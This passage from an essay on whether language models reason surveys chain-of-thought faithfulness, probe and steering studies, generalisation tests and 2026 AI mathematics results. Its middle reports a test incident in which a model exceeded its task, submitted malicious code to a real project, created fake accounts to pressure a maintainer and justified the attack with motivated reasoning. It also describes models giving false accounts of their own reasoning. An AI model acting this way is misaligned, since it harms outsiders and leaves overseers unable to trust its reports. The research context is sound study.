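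In a third case, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer to the cosine problem was 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is actually about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to reach the new one. Given a similar suggestion about the square root, the model still found the correct value, but its written steps looked no more plausible than those for the cosine.

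### People misreport their reasons too

There is plenty of evidence that people give false accounts of how they reached a conclusion. This is the obvious reply to a critic who might take the model's false claim that it carried the 1 as proof that it only imitates reasoning.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose those further to the right more often (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right). When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead explain them using common ideas about why people choose things. They argued that this is why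 outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to give the same explanations.

In a 2005 study of "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain the choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some of them praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. A developer does the same thing to a chatbot by rewriting its earlier recommendation and then asking for its reasons.

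Anthropic's account of the addition case closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of the shoppers. In both, the explanation comes from general knowledge of how such things are usually explained. A person or a model can therefore give an accurate explanation without any inner access, if the usual explanation happens to fit. One could test this by having a different model write the explanation from only the question and the answer. If its explanation fits the first model's calculation just as well, the first model's report didn't depend on any special knowledge of itself.

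If a false report showed that a model hadn't reasoned, it would show the same for people, and hardly anyone wants to say that. In the addition case, the network did work out the sum, whatever one calls the process, and then described the process wrongly. But the comparison with people doesn't show that the model reasons. The shoppers were choosing between identical stockings, so they had no good reason to prefer one pair and may not have reasoned much themselves.

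A plausible explanation doesn't prove that reasoning took place either, as the cosine example shows. People's explanations can be unreliable in the same way, which is, if anything, a reason to trust them less rather than to trust a chatbot's more. Chatbots are at least easier to check, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model a thousand times with one detail changed, which would be impractical with a person.

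Written steps are probably a more reliable explanation of an answer when the model needs them to reach it. A model could choose between two flats without writing anything first, so the reasons it lists may have played no part in the choice. It is unlikely to track 1,000 room swaps correctly unless it writes down where the tenants are. Some researchers therefore expect models to have trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks they can't do without written steps. Even on those tasks, the theoretical requirement is only that the text carry the necessary information to the next step, so the model could use words that mean something different to the reader.

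## When in the process the answer is settled

The reasons a model writes can change its answer only if the answer isn't already settled when it writes them. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picked a rhyme before it began the line, and a chatbot might likewise settle on Park Road before it writes anything about damp. In 2026, several research groups looked for such early answers and found them often on easy questions but much less often on hard ones.

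### How to find an answer before the model gives it

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, record its activations at a chosen point and label each recording with the answer the model eventually gave. If the probe can predict the model's answers to new questions, the activations at that point contain information about those answers. For yes-or-no choices, the usual score is the AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

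A simpler method is to force an answer. As in Lanham's test, researchers cut the chain of thought short, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and see what the model writes next.

Steering tests whether a pattern in the activations affects the answer. Let $\mu_+$ be the average activations in cases where the model ended up saying yes, and $\mu_-$ the average where it said no. The researchers subtract one from the other and add the result to the activations $h$ while the model runs:

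$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards answering yes, and a negative one towards no. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers also need to test a push of similar size in an unrelated direction.

### Recall questions and science questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. A probe could extract almost nothing from the activations at a single token, so they used one that combines many tokens and weights the informative ones more heavily. For comparison, they had another language model read the chain of thought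 up to the same point and report which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were very accurate from the start, while the model that read the text needed much more of it to predict the answer accurately. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading never changed. On GPQA, the probes were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually, as did the model that read the text.

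The researchers measured the gap by comparing how quickly the probe and the text reader became more accurate over the course of the chain. They took the difference between the two slopes and averaged it:

| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA (hard science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means that the text and the activations revealed the answer at the same pace. On hard questions, R1 was near zero, but GPT-OSS still had a gap about half as large as its gap on MMLU. The measure ignores any constant lead, so a probe that stayed 20 percentage points ahead of the text would score zero.

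Whether a task is easy depends on the model. On MMLU, the answers of the smallest version of R1, which has 1.5 billion weights, were close to unreadable at the start of the chain and became clear only in the second half.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after a probe can already read its answer. One explanation they give is that training rewards a correct answer and does little to discourage extra text, so the model need not be putting on a show for the reader. Stopping generation once the probe was confident enough saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

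Backtracking was more informative. Steps where R1 reconsidered, went back or had a sudden realization made up 2.0% of steps in MMLU chains where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, compared with 4.5% in the other chains. So a "wait" in the text is some evidence of real uncertainty. But the paper's summary is too strong in saying that such steps occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's reading, since they still occurred in confident chains at nearly half the rate of the others.

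The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading, which would fit text that reflects a change that has already happened. GPT-OSS showed the opposite order, which would fit text that helps cause the change. The results depended heavily on how many steps apart the two events could be and still count as close together.

### A sudden jump in confidence

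Recall questions are where we'd most expect written reasoning to be idle. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded problems that the model could already solve without it. They used mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA, and forced an answer after every sentence of the chain. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its leading answer after $i$ sentences, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase:

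$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every chain has a largest increase, so the definition guarantees a boundary. When GPT-OSS-20B solved competition mathematics problems, the boundary was sharp, with the largest increase typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary also came well before the end, often after 13–23% of the tokens for Google's Gemma 4 and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the problem. After the boundary, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, but their confidence stayed high.

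Scalena and colleagues tested which text mattered by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's working on AIME problems by up to 5. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they left that text alone and changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model gave its original answer 95% of the time.

They call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong. When they changed half of the later numbers, the model kept its answer only 72% of the time, and changing text that has no effect should never change the answer. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because the correct working was still in the context and the model could rely on it. And a check can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing. An accountant who adds up a column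 twice usually gets the same total, but would correct it if the totals differed.

Before the boundary, the written steps clearly had an effect. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reached fairly high confidence in one answer and then switched to another. Chains with such a switch averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

### Choosing a tool before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two sets of requests along with descriptions of available tools. For each request, the model had to either call a tool or reply without one. Just before the first token of reasoning, a probe could predict this choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets. The probe's prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases.

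The researchers then steered the models on 100 new requests for each direction. This table gives the share of choices that flipped under the strongest push:

| Model and test set | Pushed away from a tool | Pushed towards a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A control direction of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, flipped none of the choices, so the earlier flips weren't just the result of disturbing the network.

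The written reasoning often justified the new choice. One user asked the model to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's output said that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning included the fact that the tool only adjusts the volume, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other language models sorted such changes into categories and agreed on 58 of the cases where Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the new reasoning contained invented facts or user intentions, and in the other 5 it contained a good objection but dismissed it.

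Sometimes the push failed. When a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, Qwen3-4B generated a long passage about whether that was a city or a state, then called the weather tool anyway.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, got similar results from five small chat models on yes-or-no questions. One steered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The control was less clean here, since random directions also flipped a fair number of answers, though the probe's direction always flipped more. The random flips apparently happened because a badly disturbed model starts to guess. Cox and colleagues had little success steering a reasoning model.

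Both groups kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer, so their experiments show that the direction influences the choice, but not that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began. A better test would be to push only before the first token. Under the strongest push towards a tool on When2Call, Qwen3-4B flipped 62% of the time when it reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. The written reasoning may have amplified the push, although a longer output also gives the push more tokens to act on.

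### Readable is not the same as decided

A probe may predict a model's answer by picking up something about the question, much as a pollster can often predict people's votes from their age and address before those people have thought about the election. Cox and colleagues think their probes detected general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer.

Their data include a good example of an answer that probes could predict but that could still change. On the task of saying whether a sentence contained an anachronism, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model. Yet when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model switched its answer more than half the time. Removing the reasoning altogether usually changed few answers, so the models didn't need written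 reasoning for this task, though they often followed it when it was there.

Early readings were much worse on logic questions, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88. Logic was also the task where written reasoning improved the larger models' accuracy most, as we'd expect if they worked out many of the answers as they wrote.

The answer a probe predicts early on can also change. In one example, R1 was given a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1's text identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

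Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B a question that looks easier than it is. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in only 10. Nine of those 10 came when the model reasoned at length first, but such reasoning usually ended in "walk" too. (In a first round it had seemed to help more, but only because a token limit had cut many chains off before they reached an answer.)

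Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. But it also answered "walk" in 5 of the 6 runs where the model then recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking was the default and that long reasoning sometimes overrode it late. That's possible, but those five runs could also mean that the oracle wasn't detecting a decision at all.

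The oracle was also very sensitive to how the question was worded. When Jo gave the oracle activations from the recommendation itself and asked what answer the model would give, it was right in 2 of 16 cases. When Jo asked instead whether the model would say walk or drive, it was right in 11.

Nearly all of these tasks have a short list of possible answers, and even the open-ended mathematics problems have one final result. A probe can pick only from the labels that researchers trained it on. The choice between Mill Street and Park Road would fit this format, but a plan for moving to a new city would not, and a model may not settle such a plan at any single moment. Scalena and colleagues say that their boundary might not exist in long tasks that use tools. They also note that forcing an answer interferes with the process, since the model might otherwise have kept deliberating.

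Even a decision that really is made early could be the result of reasoning. The network could compare the flats while processing the user's question, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas before it wrote "Austin".

### When a model says one thing and does another

The steered models usually wrote reasons that matched what they did. In other tasks, the stated judgement and the action come apart.

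In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose red has given 0.5, green has given 0.3 and the model has never pressed yellow. A greedy player keeps pressing red and never finds out whether yellow is better. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the actions that followed correct reasoning were greedy.

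The reasoning still helped somewhat. With ten buttons, the models tried about a quarter of them if they had to act without writing anything first. With written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger models tried 65%.

As critics of language models would predict, the smallest model also tended to press a button that appeared many times in its context, however low the reward, while the largest model mostly didn't. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards made the models explore more and brought their actions closer to their reasoning. The trained models still wrote one token at a time, so next-token prediction can't fully explain the gap between their reasoning and their actions. However, these were small and medium-sized models from 2024, and the result may be weak evidence about current ones.

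A far more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, showed a more serious gap in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing its hacking skills. The model had to retrieve data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

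During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated persona. If it had been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by editing the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks. They took the version from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the model resume the task, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

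With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 runs.

The model's actions depended on what it read, but an explicit ban had far more effect than facts that the model treated as decisive when asked. In Bratman's terms, its plan guided later steps, but it did not revise the plan when it had good reason to.

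A critic could say that Mythos 5 had no view of the matter, and that a long record of preparing an attack makes more attacking likely, while a question about harm makes a responsible answer likely. This fits the results fairly well, but it doesn't explain why models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same summary and never continued the attack. The other six models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where their answers described attacking as harmful to real people. The wording of the question mattered here too. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

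The models' reasoning during the attacks was often unhelpful to a reader. Depending on the model, possible harm to real people or systems came up in only 11–57% of the attacking runs. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that the date, 2026, must be fake.

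The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that help complete a task, though they had little information about the training. Unlike R1's extra text on recall questions, such reasoning could mislead a person or program checking it for dangerous behaviour, because it presents the attack as harmless.

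Similar behavior recurred in 100 simulated scenarios, each run several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. These rates are hard to interpret because Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognized far more often that they might be in an alignment test.

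## What success and failure on unfamiliar problems show

If a language model only recombines familiar text, it should do well on familiar problems and badly on altered or new ones. Researchers can test this prediction without looking inside the network. They alter a problem without changing its logic, or pose one that nobody has solved, and check the model's answer. Between 2023 and 2025, the results often supported the critics, but in 2026, language models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

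### Small changes to familiar problems

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a model trained to predict text would do better on a task when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "damp" becomes "qnzc". The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A year later, the same group tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the likeliest sentences to 47% on the least likely.

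So the probability of the answer is one of several things that affect accuracy. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 decode such messages step by step with different shifts. Accuracy was unusually high at 13, the shift people use most online, which looks like an effect of memory. Otherwise it tended to fall as the shift grew and rise again towards 25. Memory alone is unlikely to explain that pattern, which looks as if the model were counting through the alphabet, sometimes making mistakes, and counting in the other direction when that was shorter.

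Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) ran a similar test on school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Changing the names in a problem affected accuracy less than changing the numbers, and a strong model such as GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point on average.

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, since small kiwis still count, but several models subtracted the five. Across all such problems, accuracy fell by about 66 percentage points for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for the early version of o1.

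That is a serious fault in an adviser, because people who ask about flats include many irrelevant details. But children make the same kind of mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked 97 primary school pupils the age of a captain whose ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and 76 of them combined the numbers to get an answer. They could add, but had learned that every number in a school problem is meant to be used. A model trained on school problems could easily pick up the same habit, so the kiwi mistake doesn't show that it can't do the arithmetic or follow the rest of the problem.

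### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles that the researchers could make gradually harder. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

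Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but they all failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution, perhaps because its training data contained far fewer examples of that puzzle.

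The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began partly as a joke and listed a Claude model as co-author, but it raised two good objections. First, some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the Apple researchers counted models as failing when they didn't solve them. Second, the models couldn't have written out a full solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. It takes 32,767 moves, which at roughly ten tokens a move is over 300,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models wrote a correct one.

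The output limit can't explain everything, though. The models also failed on ten discs, where the 1,023 moves would take only about 10,000 tokens. A small, constant rate of error could account for part of this. If a model gets each move right with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is:

$$q^{\,2^n - 1}$$

If the model has a probability $q = 0.999$ of getting each move right, it solves 88% of towers with 7 discs, 36% of those with 10, and practically none with 15. Its accuracy on each move stays the same, although on a graph the decline looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning. This calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

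Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tackled the error rate in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a long chain of thought, work out one move at a time, and took votes among repeated answers. The system solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so the model didn't discover it, but the result shows that the earlier failures weren't a fixed limit on what a next-token predictor can carry out.

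### Chains of thought outside the training data

Nobody can be sure which problems are unfamiliar to a large commercial model. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore trained very small models from scratch. The models learned to transform strings of letters, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet or rotating the order, and to write out the steps. They were almost perfect on problems like the ones in training. They mostly failed on strings of a different length or transformations they hadn't practised, though they still wrote steps that looked like the usual ones. Sometimes the steps were right but the answer was wrong. A little extra training on the new kind of problem usually fixed these failures.

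The experiment shows that a fluent chain of thought can be an imitation that breaks down as soon as the problem changes. It can't show that all chains of thought are like that, because these models were trained only on a few operations on letters, which did little to encourage more general learning. Yuan and colleagues also used string operations, and their model learned to handle new and longer combinations of them after reinforcement learning.

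### Altered problems at research level

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder version of the altered-problem test. It contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, who often made them by changing something in a calculation from a recent paper. Each problem has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, and a typical one would take a world expert up to a day.

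One of them concerns a black hole in a universe with four dimensions, while the published calculation uses five. An agent has to derive the equations for four dimensions and write a program to solve them numerically. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM-5.3 found the paper and used its formulas unchanged, which is what critics would expect of a system that recombines familiar text. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem, taking its starting data from a paper although the question specified different data. It did not make this mistake without web access.

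GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM-5.3 21. Brittleness hasn't disappeared, but it varies too much between current models to follow simply from the fact that they predict tokens.

Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that Astra had seen leaked answers, partly because some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own problems. But several of Astra's correct answers at first seemed wrong, until the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. A model that had copied a leaked solution would have repeated its error.

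Memory played a large part. Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems, many of which require formulas that the question doesn't provide. The models had evidently memorized much of the research literature, but they also had to choose the right formulas, adapt them and calculate with them. A sharp distinction between remembering and reasoning therefore doesn't fit these results well.

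Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends known results with known techniques. In their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when stuck.

### Proofs that nobody had written

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields, all by an unreleased model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singles out the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Imagine a long list of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns:

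$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p$$

Suppose 99% of the equations can be true at once. The conjecture is that, for a large enough $p$, finding values that make 1% of them true is still NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a huge class that includes many difficult ones. The conjecture implies that for many practical optimization problems, nobody can do even slightly better than the standard approximations without solving those difficult problems too.

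OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the written version almost unreadable and told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". (A code here is a way of writing out a solution with so much redundancy that a few spot checks can expose a false one.) After several weeks of study with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test", according to the lecture abstract in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). The Hadamard code is old, and earlier attempts to prove the conjecture with it had got stuck.

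A critic could say that the model has once again recombined familiar elements, and other results support this description. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer recalls finding the trick, along with two recent papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and added that mathematicians themselves supposedly have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If this counts as recombining, so does much of human mathematics, and we can no longer expect a model to fail on new problems just because it recombines.

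Some answers also went against what the training text made likely. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ steps, and since the 1960s researchers have tried to find the smallest possible exponent, $\omega$. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that $\omega = 2$. A model that repeated the specialists' usual answer would have output 2, but in November, OpenAI proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. Quanta Magazine describes an AI's discovery of a mathematical object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

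These are no longer isolated cases. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. (The title is a joke at the critics' expense.) In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can be lucky finds, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

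### Games without instructions

Mathematics has an enormous literature, so even a new theorem is related to familiar work. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to have as little familiar content as possible. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%.

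By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software setup and 99.9% with an alternative one, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup carries forward notes that the model selects. The alternative also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the alternative, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

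Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the difference to the surrounding software. The software matters, but as ARC Prize describes it, it only gives the model back its own earlier work and adds no information about the games. A person playing with only a notepad and no memory would also score lower, but we wouldn't conclude that their usual score came from their memory rather than from them. The comparison shows that the standard score understates what the model can do when it keeps its train of thought, and that any score applies to a model in a particular setup.

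Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it didn't win by trying everything. As it played, it wrote down the rules it had inferred in its own shorthand, recording details such as the current level, the direction one part was facing and the lengths of others. This impressed the sceptic Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for systems that explicitly build symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) feels vindicated that Astra does this, but says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and expects more trouble on open-ended real-world tasks than on tasks with checkable answers. That would matter for the flats, since a program can check a proof or a game score but not whether forty minutes on a bus is worth €170 a month.

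### From performance to process

The list of reasons for choosing Park Road was poor evidence that the model had compared the options, because the model was likely to produce such a list whether or not it had. A correct proof of an open problem is better evidence that the model worked something out. Let $E$ now be such a proof, $D$ the hypothesis that the model worked it out in some way, and $S$ the hypothesis that it retrieved a stored answer.

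OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so let $P(E \mid D)$ be 0.1. If nobody had ever written the proof, the model could hardly have stored it, so let $P(E \mid S)$ be one in a million, to allow for a forgotten paper. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence favours $D$ over $S$ by 100,000 to 1. Someone who began by thinking $S$ a thousand times more likely than $D$ would end up thinking $D$ a hundred times more likely than $S$. These numbers are invented, but no reasonable choice makes it likely that these systems can only repeat stored answers.

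The network might have "worked it out in some way" by following general rules of logic, or by combining thousands of narrow rules of thumb, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do when it adds numbers. If both methods would produce the proof equally often, the proof isn't evidence for one over the other. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, to show that behaviour alone never settles what goes on inside. No such table could fit into a real network, so the new proofs count against simple lookup, but not against every unfamiliar process that would fit.

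*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* suggests asking whether a model's reasoning is human-level instead of whether it is human-like. The results in mathematics settle whether it is human-level for many problems, but they do not settle whether it is human-like.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from repeated attempts and outside checks. When OpenAI published an earlier set of ten solutions in the summer, Willison (2026) noted that it gave the cost of each one but not how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. The October release did include a total, and the success rate was about 9%, which is very different from solving any problem posed.

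Failed attempts can't explain the successes, though. Suppose a short proof involves 100 choices, each between two options that look equally good, and only one option is right each time. A system that picked at random would succeed with probability:

$$2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

Trying 4,000 times makes no practical difference. But if something outside the model reported after each choice whether it was right, at most 200 tries would be enough, and the model would need no insight. Lean can't give that feedback alone, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem. A product that combines a model with other software might provide more guidance. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved a well-known conjecture about quantum computing by running a Claude model inside its own research software, and Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture,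 doesn't know how much the software contributed.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each of OpenAI's October results used about as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. That rules out huge teams of agents working in parallel on each problem, but the model could still have made many attempts with that much computing. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

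Aaronson notes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results, but none that had a version checked in Lean. The check makes a theorem trustworthy whatever produced it, but it doesn't show how the model found the proof. A model can reach a valid proof by a route that appears nowhere in it, just as human mathematicians leave their false starts out of the published version.

Willison reports that with the earlier set of ten, OpenAI released a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from unpublished reasoning. Like the reply that described carrying the 1, this reconstruction may not match what happened. Nobody has yet traced the internal computation behind any of these proofs the way Lindsey and colleagues traced the route from Dallas to Austin.

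## Language models as the people in a social simulation

In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, each household belongs to one of two groups and moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own. Even if every household would be happy on a fairly mixed street, their moves can produce a segregated town. Researchers use agent-based models to run this kind of experiment. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* that the experiment can show that a rule is enough to produce the pattern in the model, but not that real people follow the rule.

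Such rules leave out what people say to each other. According to *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), most models of public opinion represent one person's influence on another as a shift in a number, so the simulated people never make arguments. In *Is Language Social Action?*, Castelle (2026) adds that the agents in this tradition cooperate, defect or trade but never speak. These agents choose from a short list of actions, while a language model repeatedly selects one of about 100,000 tokens. But a program still has to turn those tokens into an action, so the researcher must decide which text counts as moving house or buying a bicycle.

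### Inside a simulated person

The best-known simulated people live in Smallville, a small town in a simple video game. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave each of its 25 characters a one-paragraph biography and used ChatGPT to generate what they did over two days of game time. One of them, John, comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The software then does the following:

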